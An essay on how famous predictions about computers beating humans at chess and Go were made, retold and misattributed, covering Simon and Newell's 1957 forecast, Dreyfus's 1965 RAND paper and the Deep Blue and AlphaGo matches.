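# Famous Quotations Predicting Game-Playing AI: Their Sources and Their Reliability

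## How a quoted prediction is checked, and when the machines won

Since the 1950s, computer scientists, philosophers, chess players and journalists have predicted when a machine would beat the best human players of chess and of Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Machines have now won at both, so anyone can check the predictions. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often do, and they tend to cite the same few quotations as evidence that experts expect too much of AI or too little. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the quotations are genuine and typical.

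In March 2016, two weeks after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Tech Insider (2016) reported that AI experts in the 1990s had not expected computers to beat humans at Go until 2100 or later. That claim is based on one remark that the astrophysicist Piet Hut made to a newspaper in 1997. The story quotes no AI researcher from the 1990s.

The provenance of a quotation is its documented path from its first appearance to the version in circulation. Its primary source is the text, recording or dataset in which it first appeared. A retelling is any later version, whether it quotes, paraphrases or summarises. A misattribution credits a statement to the wrong person, group, publication or date, for example by crediting one astrophysicist's prediction to "AI experts".

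### Seven things to establish

Anyone checking a quoted prediction needs to know who made it, what that person knew about the subject, the exact words, the date, and the event predicted. They also need any conditions that limit when the prediction applies and any hedges that signal the speaker's uncertainty, both of which are easy to lose in retelling. Finally, they need to know whether the speaker volunteered the prediction or was answering a set question.

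In an invented example, a programmer of Go software tells a magazine in June 1996, "A computer will probably beat a professional at Go within twenty years, if it can use all the hardware it wants." The prediction is correct, because AlphaGo beat a professional in October 2015, eight months before the June 2016 deadline. Changing a single detail of the prediction can change the verdict.

| Item | Altered version | Effect on the score |
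|---|---|---|
| Speaker | An astronomer makes the remark | Still right, but no longer evidence about people who build Go programs |
| Exact words | "Not for twenty years" | Wrong, because the win came eight months too soon |
| Date | The remark dates from 1994 and the magazine reprinted it | Wrong, because the deadline moves to 2014 |
| Event | "Beat the world's top-ranked player" | Wrong by eleven months |
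| Condition | "If it runs on a home computer" | Untested by AlphaGo's win |
| Hedge | "Certainly" for "probably" | Still right, and deserving of more credit |
| Volunteered or elicited | The programmer is one of fifty people answering a poll | Still right, but only one answer in fifty |

The condition about hardware is more realistic than it may seem. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, describes a version distributed over 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. A distributed version of this kind played the professional.

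Hedged predictions are harder to score, but a reader can assign them a probability. The Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If "probably" means 70 per cent, the programmer's penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 for being right, and would have been 0.7² = 0.49 for being wrong. The penalty for "certainly" is 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. Someone still has to decide what "probably" meant, and a speaker who said "maybe" twenty years ago may have had no number in mind.

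An elicited forecast is a prediction given in answer to a set question in a poll or survey. It is better evidence of what a profession thinks than the same words volunteered or said in an interview, because a survey includes dull answers as well as bold ones. Volunteered and interview remarks get into print because the speaker felt strongly or a reporter found them striking, and they then have to be striking enough for others to repeat. Survivorship is the distortion that results when the predictions people remember are not typical of those made.

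A genuine quotation from one expert can hide disagreement among experts. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at the 1984 conference of the ACM, a professional society for computing, could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human chess player. A panel is less systematic than a survey, but several people did answer the same question. By accurately quoting only one of them, a reporter could have told readers either that experts thought a computer victory was impossible or that they expected one.

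Remarks made after the event are not forecasts of either kind. Business Insider's *A Google AI program just beat a human champion* reports the reaction of Martin Müller, who studies game-playing programs at the University of Alberta, to the news of AlphaGo's first win. He said that a week earlier his answer would have been "no way". Francesca Rossi of IBM told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that AI researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". Both remarks are good evidence of surprise, but neither gives a date that anyone could have checked beforehand. Rossi was also speaking for colleagues whose views nobody had counted.

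### Said, reported, right

Arguments about these quotations tend to mix up whether someone made the prediction, whether it was reported faithfully, and whether it was right. Showing that someone made it requires the primary source or, failing that, a retelling close to it. Checking whether a retelling is faithful requires comparing it with the original. Checking whether the prediction was right requires comparing the original wording, not the retelling, with the record of matches.

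The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Tech Insider opened its article with the claim about AI experts, but a few paragraphs later it quoted Hut and correctly gave his profession, so a reader who finished the article could correct its opening. Catching the misattribution doesn't show that AI researchers foresaw the result, though. They may have been just as wrong, and finding out takes other evidence. People also often make the opposite mistake when a prediction turns out badly wrong, and take the size of the error as a sign that the whole field shared it.

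Some claims do not identify who predicted what. *AlphaGo*, a page by DeepMind, the company that built the program, describes the victory as coming "a decade before experts thought possible". The passage names no experts and gives no date for their opinion, so the claim cannot be scored until somebody finds the forecasts behind it.

### What counts as winning

In chess and Go both players see the whole board, and in principle a computer could play either game perfectly by following every line of play to its end. Silver and colleagues estimate that a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, compared with about 250 and 150 in Go. That gives roughly 10¹²⁴ possible sequences in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, evaluated 200 million positions a second. At that speed, checking every continuation three moves deep for each side would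 take about nine seconds in chess and two weeks in Go.

Both totals are far too large to search completely, so size is only part of the difficulty. Chess programs stop the search early and estimate who stands better, and Deep Blue's builders wrote the rules for that estimate by hand. This approach was hard to apply to Go, whose players judge groups of stones by patterns they call "light" or "heavy". Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains that such concepts are much harder to turn into an algorithm than the rules of the game. AlphaGo instead learned its estimates from games.

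Go players also customarily even out a contest with handicap stones, extra stones that are placed on the board at the start and each give the weaker player a free move. With enough of them a poor program can beat a master, so "a computer beats a human at Go" can describe many different events. The Ing Foundation in Taiwan, which sponsored an annual computer Go tournament from 1985 to 2000, offered separate prizes for different handicaps. Its prize list, preserved at computer-go.info, has fourteen levels, all for beating trainee professionals. The lowest paid 100,000 Taiwanese dollars for a win with 17 stones, and the highest offered 40 million for winning four games out of seven on even terms. A program called HandTalk won the 11-stone prize in 1997, but nobody ever won the next one, at nine stones.

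Long before AlphaGo, Go programs beat professionals on small boards or with handicaps. Chaslot, Hoock and colleagues (2008) reported that programs had defeated professionals "for the first time in history", either on a 9-by-9 board or on the full 19-by-19 board with a handicap of nine stones, and soon afterwards eight. On the small board, these wins were not the first. The list at computer-go.info shows that the professional Janice Kim lost a 9-by-9 game in August 1997 to a program with a three-stone handicap, while playing several games at once, and that Guo Juan lost one of three fast 9-by-9 games in June 2007. Silver and colleagues (2016) reported the first win over a professional on the full board without a handicap, and the list has no earlier case. Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote that paper, wrote in *AlphaGo* (2016), the post that announced the result, that no program had ever beaten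 a professional before. That claim is true only of full-board games without a handicap, and his statement left out both conditions.

Whether a prediction that a computer would "beat a professional" by 2010 came true depends on terms that most speakers never stated. "Beats humans" is even vaguer, because it could refer to beginners. Katja Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987. "Beats the world champion" is nearly exact in chess, which had a reigning champion to beat, but Go has several international titles and no single world champion. Lee Sedol had won 18 of those titles by 2016, but Ke Jie was ranked first, so a forecast about "the champion" could be counted as fulfilled when either man lost.

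In chess, a prediction that a computer will beat the world champion can refer to a single game or a match. *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine, records that the computer won its opening game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 but lost the match 4–2. A prediction that a computer would beat the champion by the end of 1996 was therefore correct only if it meant a single game.

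A program can also win a match without being the better player. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), Jonathan Schaeffer and Plaat argued that Deep Blue's 1997 victory had not shown it to be better than the best humans. They thought Kasparov had played better chess but wasted his chances, and noted that the machine had not faced the other leading grandmasters. This is a fair objection to a result based on six games, but it does not affect a prediction that was only about winning. Grace raises the same doubt about AlphaGo's three games against Ke Jie, but answers that a later version won 89 of 100 games against the version Ke had faced. She considers 2017 a reasonable date for play at the top human level.

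### The dates

Four matches serve here as milestones, the defined events used to score predictions. IBM documents the chess match, as do Schaeffer and Plaat. Silver and colleagues document the games against Fan Hui, then the European champion. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported the clean sweep in the last match, against Ke Jie, whom Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, described as world number one.

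| Match | Date | Score for the machine | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v. Garry Kasparov | 3–11 May 1997 | 3½–2½ | First match win over a reigning world chess champion, at tournament time limits |
| AlphaGo v. Fan Hui | 5–9 October 2015 | 5–0 | First win over a Go professional on the full board without handicap |
| AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol | 9–15 March 2016 | 4–1 | Match win over a holder of many international Go titles |
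| AlphaGo v. Ke Jie | 23–27 May 2017 | 3–0 | Match win over the top-ranked Go player |

The first and last Go matches were nineteen months apart. The choice of match hardly matters for a prediction that a machine win was a century away, but it can decide whether a prediction that named a year was right. It is fair to score such a prediction against the event the speaker named and, if the wording fits more than one event, to give the result for each.

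AlphaGo beat Fan Hui behind closed doors in October 2015, but DeepMind announced the match only on 27 January 2016, a day before the date on the printed paper. The October date determines whether a prediction came true, but for more than three months afterwards, the public evidence available to forecasters still suggested that programs could not beat professionals without a handicap. On the list at computer-go.info, no program before AlphaGo had beaten a professional on the full board with fewer than four handicap stones. The program Zen had won with four in March 2012. In November 2015, the Chinese professional Lian Xiao played three games against DolBaram, another strong program. He won when it had four stones and when it had five, and lost only when it had six.

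## Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer chess champion within ten years

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, told a banquet audience in Pittsburgh that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty-nine and a half years later. Writers who think experts expect too much of AI have cited the prediction for decades. The prediction is unusually well sourced, because a journal printed the talk within months.

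### Who spoke and who wrote

The audience was the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to practical decisions such as scheduling factory production. Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of the talk, opened the first 1958 issue of the society's journal, *Operations Research*. Allen Newell worked with Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and belonged to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. According to the journal's note, Simon presented the paper, but both men were responsible for its content. They justified this arrangement with a verse from Genesis in which Isaac hears Jacob's voice but feels what he takes to be Esau's hands.

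The "I" of the text is Simon. Conversable Economist's *How Adam Smith's Idea of the Division of Labor* (2019) reprints a passage in which the speaker counts himself among the "underdogs" who trained in economics and political science, as Simon had. It is therefore correct to credit the spoken words to Simon and the prediction to both men.

### The four predictions and the reasons for them

Simon's subject was management. He argued that operations researchers had learned to handle well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most problems executives face are ill-structured, because the goal is vague or no workable procedure exists. People handle these with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee a solution. Simon claimed that researchers now understood heuristics well enough to program them into computers.

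His evidence was a list of programs, which Conversable Economist quotes at length in another post. One program, by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen, learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. The Logic Theorist, which Simon and Newell had written with the programmer J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems in logic. Other computers designed small electric motors, composed music, and played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Several more knew "the rudiments of chess". Simon warned his listeners that successful examples were "still very few". He then said that these developments, and the speed of research, made him willing to predict that within ten years:

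1. a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value";
4. most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

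*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a critique of the field by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, quotes all four predictions in full. Conversable Economist's version ends the fourth at "qualitative statements", and on that wording almost any theory expressed in words would count as a success.

All four predictions are unhedged, and only the one about chess has a condition. Simon went on to say that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He put no date on that claim, so it is a mistake to judge it by the 1967 deadline.

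The evidence was thinnest for chess. According to Dreyfus, Newell surveyed the problem in 1955 and found the mechanisms he was proposing "so complicated that it is impossible to predict whether they will work". In the next two years, a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board, and Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM computer played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. These were real advances, but they gave little basis for estimating how long it would take to get from a passable amateur to a world champion.

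### How they turned out

The ten years ended on 14 November 1967, and the chess prediction had plainly failed. Malik's August 1968 column for the *Spectator*, *The brain game*, described the progress of a program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The program had entered a tournament in Boston the previous year, in a low amateur class, and had once beaten a player from the class above. At a computing congress in Edinburgh it won 27 games, drew eight and lost 25. The condition about the rules doesn't excuse the failure, since organisers were willing to let a program compete and no program was good enough for a ban to matter.

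Even the 1997 match fulfils the prediction only on a loose reading of "champion". That October, Sullivan (1997) scored all four predictions for an internet mailing list in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, and pointed out that Kasparov and Deep Blue had not been playing for the title. Crocker (1997) replied that the machine would probably have failed to get through the qualifying rounds, because IBM had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. The prediction came true about thirty years late if it was about playing strength, but Deep Blue did not fulfil it if it was about holding the title.

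The theorem prediction also failed by its deadline. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby thought a machine had come close, and praised a geometry program for discovering a new proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. But Dreyfus found that other writers credited the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD, and the theorem is one of the first in Euclid. The nearest match Sullivan found was from 1996, when software at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question that mathematicians had failed to answer for more than sixty years. The proof was new and important, but the software had not discovered the theorem, because Herbert Robbins had posed the question in the 1930s.

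Nobody can score the music prediction exactly, because Simon did not say how many critics had to agree. He told his audience that "a competent judge" already found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting, which suggests he thought computers were close to fulfilling the prediction. Even in 1997, Sullivan could not think of any music that fulfilled it, and he asked other members of the list for an example.

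The record is clearer for psychology. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies still ran no simulations of thought in 1969, although its co-founder George Miller favoured the new approach. In 1965–66 its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that most of the younger psychologists in his own department "did not become believers" either. Gigerenzer and Goldstein say the idea became widely accepted when personal computers arrived in laboratories in the late 1970s. By then many psychologists described thinking as computation, but Simon's prediction about "most theories" was a stronger claim.

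### Why chess took forty years

Simon and Newell expected programs to improve by imitating the way people play. A strong human player considers only a few promising moves, and they hoped that heuristics would let a computer be equally selective. In 1958, they described a chess program they had written with Shaw. Dreyfus reports that it lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

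Deep Blue relied far more on speed. In their half of a 1997 paper with Seirawan, *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata wrote that it examined billions of positions for each move, whereas a human player almost certainly never looks at more than 1,000 branches. Computers of the 1950s could not have searched on that scale. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a millionfold in forty, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second would correspond very roughly to 200 a second in 1957.

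A millionfold gain in speed also lets a chess computer search only about nine turns deeper, or four and a half moves for each player. Simon and Munakata put Deep Blue's branching factor, the number of moves it effectively had to consider at each turn, at four or five. Each further turn multiplies the work by that factor, so a computer *k* times faster can search about log *k* / log *b* turns deeper, where *b* is the branching factor. The estimate of nine turns takes *b* as 4.5.

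Simon and Munakata used the same reasoning to argue that speed was not the whole explanation. Deep Blue's speed doubled between its 1996 defeat and its 1997 victory, enough for less than half a turn of extra depth, yet the grandmasters who watched thought the quality of its play had changed. Simon and Munakata credited most of the improvement to chess knowledge: a large library of openings, better estimates of who was ahead, and the ability to weigh features differently depending on the kind of position. Simon had some stake in this conclusion, because it left room for the methods he had championed. The psychologist Fernand Gobet, who had worked with him, wrote in a 2001 obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, that Simon was pleased with the result but disappointed that brute force had achieved it. The programs of 1957 lacked both the speed and the knowledge, and Simon had allowed researchers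 ten years to supply them.

### The 1958 restatement

Newell, Shaw and Simon returned to the predictions in 1958, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes. It probably comes from Newell and Simon's *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, a RAND report whose surviving copy is dated January 1959. They recalled having predicted "in another place" that within ten years a computer would prove an important theorem and compose aesthetically significant music. They also predicted that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give computers the problem-solving power to do it. They did not mention the chess champion or the theories of psychology, and they no longer required the theorem to be "new".

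In the passage, the three researchers repeated two of the four predictions and left out the one about chess, which became the famous one. Dreyfus wrote that Simon had "revised his earlier prediction" because of the new chess program. The passage doesn't support reading this as a quiet withdrawal of the chess prediction, since the researchers gave their experience with chess as a reason for confidence and also omitted the prediction about psychology. A theorem and a piece of music were also the natural examples for a report on creative thinking. Dreyfus himself continued to hold Simon to the original date, and hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare the predictions with the results.

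### Simon's defence

The predictions had critics from the start. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), the RAND mathematician Richard Bellman mockingly advised would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. He also objected to Simon's statement that machines now existed "that think, that learn, and that create". In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised his complaint as being that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and set out to answer each charge. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon and Newell as replying that the disputed verbs meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

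Simon was still unapologetic forty years later. On 24 September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, emailed him to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon replied within about an hour, giving the correct meeting and paper and advising Rapaport to read the whole article. He called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons, joking that "some people never seem to learn." The exchange survives online as Rapaport and Simon (1998).

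The email does not explain what made the exercise successful, but people who knew Simon remembered two arguments. Gobet wrote that Simon was quick to call thirty years instead of ten a rather small error. The correct comparison is forty years with ten, because the thirty years are counted from the deadline rather than the talk, so Simon was wrong by a factor of four. By the same measure, a prediction in 1957 that a computer champion was a hundred years away would have been more accurate, wrong by a factor of two and a half.

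In a memoir that appears on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, Hans Berliner, a chess master who later wrote chess programs at Carnegie Mellon, recalled Simon's other argument, that such predictions galvanised a field towards important goals. This may well be true, and Simon's predictions may have had that effect, but that is a reason to value them as encouragement, not as forecasts. In the talk, Simon had presented them as conclusions from the state of research and told the audience that he was not trying to "surprise or shock" them.

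Simon can still be defended for getting the direction right. Computers came to play chess better than people, prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, and change how psychologists describe the mind. In 1957 many educated people would have denied that any of this was possible, and he deserves credit for seeing it. But all four of the paper's predictions include the phrase "within ten years". If "will" expresses certainty, the chess prediction gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. His reasons were not much better than his dates, because the heuristic programs he cited were not what eventually beat Kasparov.

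### How others retold it

Bellman's letter of March 1958 contains one of the earliest retellings, and it already changes the prediction. As quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), he wrote of a computer dethroning "the current world chess champion". Simon had not tied the prediction to any particular champion. A later retelling at encyclopedia.com, *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, has the computer beating "a grand master", which is much easier. Computers were beating grandmasters in tournaments by the late 1980s, so this version makes Simon's error about ten years smaller.

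Others changed the speaker or the occasion. In *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* (1984), Haack credited the words to Newell alone. She gave the right year, 1957, but quoted them as an example of the grandiose expectations at the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 summer meeting that gave AI its name, so a reader could easily conclude that Newell had said them there. Berliner moved the prediction to 1956 and remembered it as Simon's inaugural address as president of the society, but the journal's note describes a banquet address and mentions no presidency. Malik, writing nine months after the deadline, attributed the claim to "a number of them", which made a prediction by two men look like a common opinion among researchers.

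Malik also left out the condition about the rules, as did the Chessprogramming wiki's own summary and a press profile of Simon reposted in the Computer Chess Club archives. The wiki and the profile give the right speaker and year, whereas Haack and Berliner keep the condition but get the speaker or the occasion wrong. A retelling that includes the condition can therefore still be wrong about other details. None of these errors affects the verdict, because the prediction fails whether it was due in 1966, 1967 or 1968, with or without the condition.

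An online list of failed AI predictions that was available in 2026 is better than most. Its entry, AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, names both men, quotes the chess prediction with its condition, identifies the paper and mentions that there were four predictions. It dates the prediction to 1958, the year it was printed, and so sets the deadline at 1968. Its only substantial mistake is saying that a computer took "the world title" in 1997. The entry is still a poor guide to what experts expected, because a list of failures leaves out forecasts that came true and researchers who made no forecasts.

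### How typical Simon was

Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) is the fullest attempt to put the early predictions in context. Muehlhauser, then an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read histories of the field and traced many published forecasts to their sources. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some, but not all, of the earliest researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and believed that Simon agreed.

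Muehlhauser also found that people commonly exaggerate the optimism of the period. In his other famous forecast, from 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some kinds of manual work, problem-solving and face-to-face service. Others were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition might need "a different type of computer than any we have today". J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, wrote in 1960 that the period in which people and computers would think best together might last 15 years, or it might last "10 or 500".

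Most of these forecasts concern human-level AI rather than chess, but the two seemed more closely linked then than they do now. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall that young AI researchers believed great chess playing held the core of human intellect. A researcher who believed that and expected human-level AI by 1980 would presumably have expected a computer chess champion by then too. There are only a handful of direct remarks about chess. Dreyfus cites a Russian cyberneticist who called Simon's ten years "conservative". Berliner remembered laughing at the prediction because he had seen nothing close to master play. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet money that no computer would beat him within a decade.

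A larger problem is that most sceptics may never have put their views in print. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention how soon human-level AI might arrive, and he suggested that sceptics may have had less motive to write about it than optimists did. If so, the record favoured optimists even before anyone began choosing quotations from it. In the earliest survey he knew of, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human-level intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. They answered after Simon's deadline had passed, and the question wasn't about chess, so their answers cannot show what his colleagues would have said in 1957.

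## Dreyfus, 1965: what he wrote about computers and chess

In the usual story, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said that computers could never play chess, and then lost to one. The story still appears in Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an online list of 23 forecasters compiled in August 2026. Dreyfus is the only one listed for being too pessimistic. According to his entry, he argued that computers "could not achieve competent chess play" and then lost to the program MacHack in 1967.

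Dreyfus did lose, but it is harder to establish what he had predicted. The evidence is *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the paper he wrote for RAND in December 1965, partly in answer to Simon's 1957 prediction of a computer chess champion within ten years. It grew out of an informal talk he gave at RAND in August 1964. One sentence on page 10 became famous, but some seldom-quoted passages come closer to a forecast.

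### The sentence on page 10

"Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, adding, as a joke about Simon's deadline, that the world championship was only two years away. In context, the sentence describes the programs of 1965. It ends a review of existing programs, in a part of the paper headed "The current state of the field of artificial intelligence". Dreyfus had just written that the latest program, by Burton Bloom of MIT, played "a stupid game" like all the others. He thought the only improvement in nine years was that programs now played badly on a full board instead of a six-by-six one.

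The word "still" ties Dreyfus's statement to that date, but an early retelling dropped it. After Dreyfus lost to MacHack, SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the moves of the game with a phrase from his paper as the only comment. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, quotes the phrase in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) as starting at "no chess program", after an ellipsis. Without "still", the words can mean either that no existing program plays amateur chess or that no program possibly could. Papert noticed the double meaning and thought it unclear who had misread whom.

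Even as a description, the sentence was harsher than Dreyfus's own evidence justified. Four pages earlier, he had quoted an assessment that Alex Bernstein's 1957 program played "passable amateur games". His information was also old. Papert complained that Dreyfus relied almost entirely on early papers reprinted in anthologies, and that the chess programs in them had played so few games that programming errors could explain their results.

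### Zeroing in and counting out

Dreyfus thought chess programs had a fundamental weakness. They could only work through possible moves, which he called "counting out", and the number of moves soon became unmanageable. Human players first noticed a promising area of the board, which he called "zeroing in". His example was a player who had been asked to think aloud. The player notices that an opposing rook has no defender, and only then counts out moves: if he pushes a pawn, the bishop may retreat, and then he has a check that wins the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions before a move. On that estimate, Dreyfus argued, the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders in turn. He concluded that cues from the whole board, at the edge of the player's attention, must have made that area look interesting.

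This may be a good account of how people play, but it does not follow that a machine has to play the same way to win. Papert objected that a player's impression of his own thinking is no evidence of how a machine must reach the same result. Dreyfus had partly conceded this. He asked whether fast, accurate computers could "bludgeon through" where people used more elegant methods, and said only experiments could show how far better machines and cleverer rules of thumb would go. He guessed from the slow progress of the previous few years that "the boundary may be near".

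### Where chess and Go fall

In Part III of the paper, on the future of the field, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and gave examples of games in each.

| Area | Games | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic (learned by repetition) | "Geography", in which players name countries by their first letter | Programmable |
| II. Non-formal (dependent on context nobody has spelled out) | Riddles | "Totally intractable" |
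| III. Simple formal (fixed rules, manageable calculation) | Nim, tic-tac-toe, checkers | Programmable |
| IV. Complex formal (fixed rules, too much to calculate) | Chess, Go | "Amenable to only a small extent" |

Dreyfus was blunter in the paper's opening summary. He wrote that only two of the four types could be programmed, and that significant developments in the other two "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain. Chess and Go belong to one of the types he said could not be programmed, so this is a forecast about them. It has no deadline, but it rules out significant progress on digital computers. The defence that Dreyfus was only describing the present is therefore right about page 10 but not about the whole paper.

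Dreyfus also wrote that any program that ignored some moves to save time would sometimes miss the winning one, so there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. For chess, however, he called this "only a practical objection", because a computer could in principle calculate every line of play. He acknowledged, too, that the difference between Areas III and IV "need not be absolute".

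Dreyfus's main argument against good computer chess was about judging positions. A program needs a definition of when a piece is in danger. That depends on which pieces attack and defend it, who is ahead, and whether a forced mate is possible, and some of those things depend on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that the machine's play "will be crude" if the programmer settles for a simple definition, and that the program will loop and be unable to play if the programmer tries to include everything. He admitted that it was "not clear" how complete the definition had to be for good or even mediocre chess. But a few pages later he wrote that programmers who borrowed human methods such as position evaluation, without the human abilities behind them, were "doomed to failure".

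Deep Blue searched so far ahead that its hand-written rules did not have to capture everything a grandmaster sees. Dreyfus had asked whether speed could make up for cruder methods, but he guessed that this approach was near its limit.

In Part III he mentioned Go only alongside chess and made no separate argument about it. According to his table, both games call for "global intuition and detailed counting out". That is a fair description of AlphaGo, which used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, and a search to work through the continuations. But AlphaGo ran on ordinary digital processors, so Dreyfus was wrong that this combination needed a different sort of computer. Until such a computer existed, he suggested, people and computers should work together. A chess player who zeroed in on an area and let a machine do the counting would be "a formidable opponent".

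### Why checkers but not chess

Dreyfus's classification depends on a sharp difference between checkers, which a computer already played well, and chess. He claimed that a checkers program could explore "all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert showed that it could not. Even with only 5 legal moves a turn, looking twenty turns ahead means examining about 95 trillion sequences, which would take a computer three years at a million sequences a second. With Papert's own estimate of 7 legal moves a turn, it would take about 2,500 years.

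He put the number at about 30 for chess. The same amount of work therefore reaches about 1.7 times as deep in checkers as in chess (log 30 / log 7), so a program that could look six turns ahead in chess could look about ten ahead in checkers. That advantage is real but only one of degree, and one would expect faster computers to erode it.

Martin and Williams (2025), who checked the chess story in detail in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, point to a second weakness. Dreyfus also put nim in Area III, but a computer can play nim perfectly without looking ahead. In nim, two players take turns removing matches from several rows, as many as they like from one row at a time, and whoever takes the last match wins. The computer writes the size of each row in binary and adds the columns without carrying. Any player who always leaves a total of zero will win. For example, rows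 of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, which total 010. Taking two matches from the first row leaves 001, 100 and 101, which total zero.

A game can be far too large to search completely and still be easy for a computer if it has a shortcut like the one in nim. Martin and Williams argue that before calling chess "uncomputable", Dreyfus had to rule out a full search, such a shortcut, and a partial search guided by rules of thumb. He was right to rule out the full search, but he gave no general argument against a shortcut. He expected the partial search to fail because he believed experts cannot turn what they know into rules.

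They think he also overlooked a fourth possibility. Deep Blue stored 700,000 past games, and when a position from one of them came up, it favoured moves that had worked for strong players. This let it use expert judgement that no expert had put into words. This is a good objection to Dreyfus's argument, but stored games help only in positions that someone has reached before. In all other positions, Deep Blue depended on the guided search that Dreyfus had expected to fail.

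### From the ten-year-old to MacHack

The ten-year-old who beat the Newell, Shaw and Simon program also became part of the story, although Dreyfus had reported the win in 1965 only as the result of one game. Jacob Brackman repeated it in the *New Yorker* on 11 June 1966. He listed Simon's four predictions, then told readers about a lovely paper by Dreyfus "which says computers can't, and won't". *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years*, a post on the blog Afflictor, reprints Brackman's item at length.

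Martin and Williams point out that Brackman's "won't" could mean either that computers would never do these things or that they would not do them within Simon's ten years. The second reading fits better, because Brackman was responding to a list of things due by 1967 and ended by noting that the championship was "only a year off". Still, "won't" makes the phrase a prediction, unlike the sentence on page 10. Anyone who repeated Brackman's phrase without the list before it would make Dreyfus appear to say that computers would never do these things.

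Dreyfus played MacHack, Richard Greenblatt's chess program, in 1967. Papert arranged the game, and wrote that he had the pleasure of seeing Dreyfus "very roundly trounced". The program played at the level of a modest club player by then. Chess for All Ages (2017) gives its provisional ratings, from the US Chess Federation's lists for that year, as 1338 at first and later 1493, about 700 points short of a master. Its opponents in its first rated tournament included players rated 2163 and 1365. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1338 should score about 1 per cent against the first and 46 per cent against the second.

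Dreyfus was weaker still. He called himself a "rank amateur", and *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*, written by a chess coach, calls him "simply a beginner". His loss to MacHack was embarrassing, but it proved only that a program could beat a beginner. The tournament ratings are better evidence that computers could now play amateur chess.

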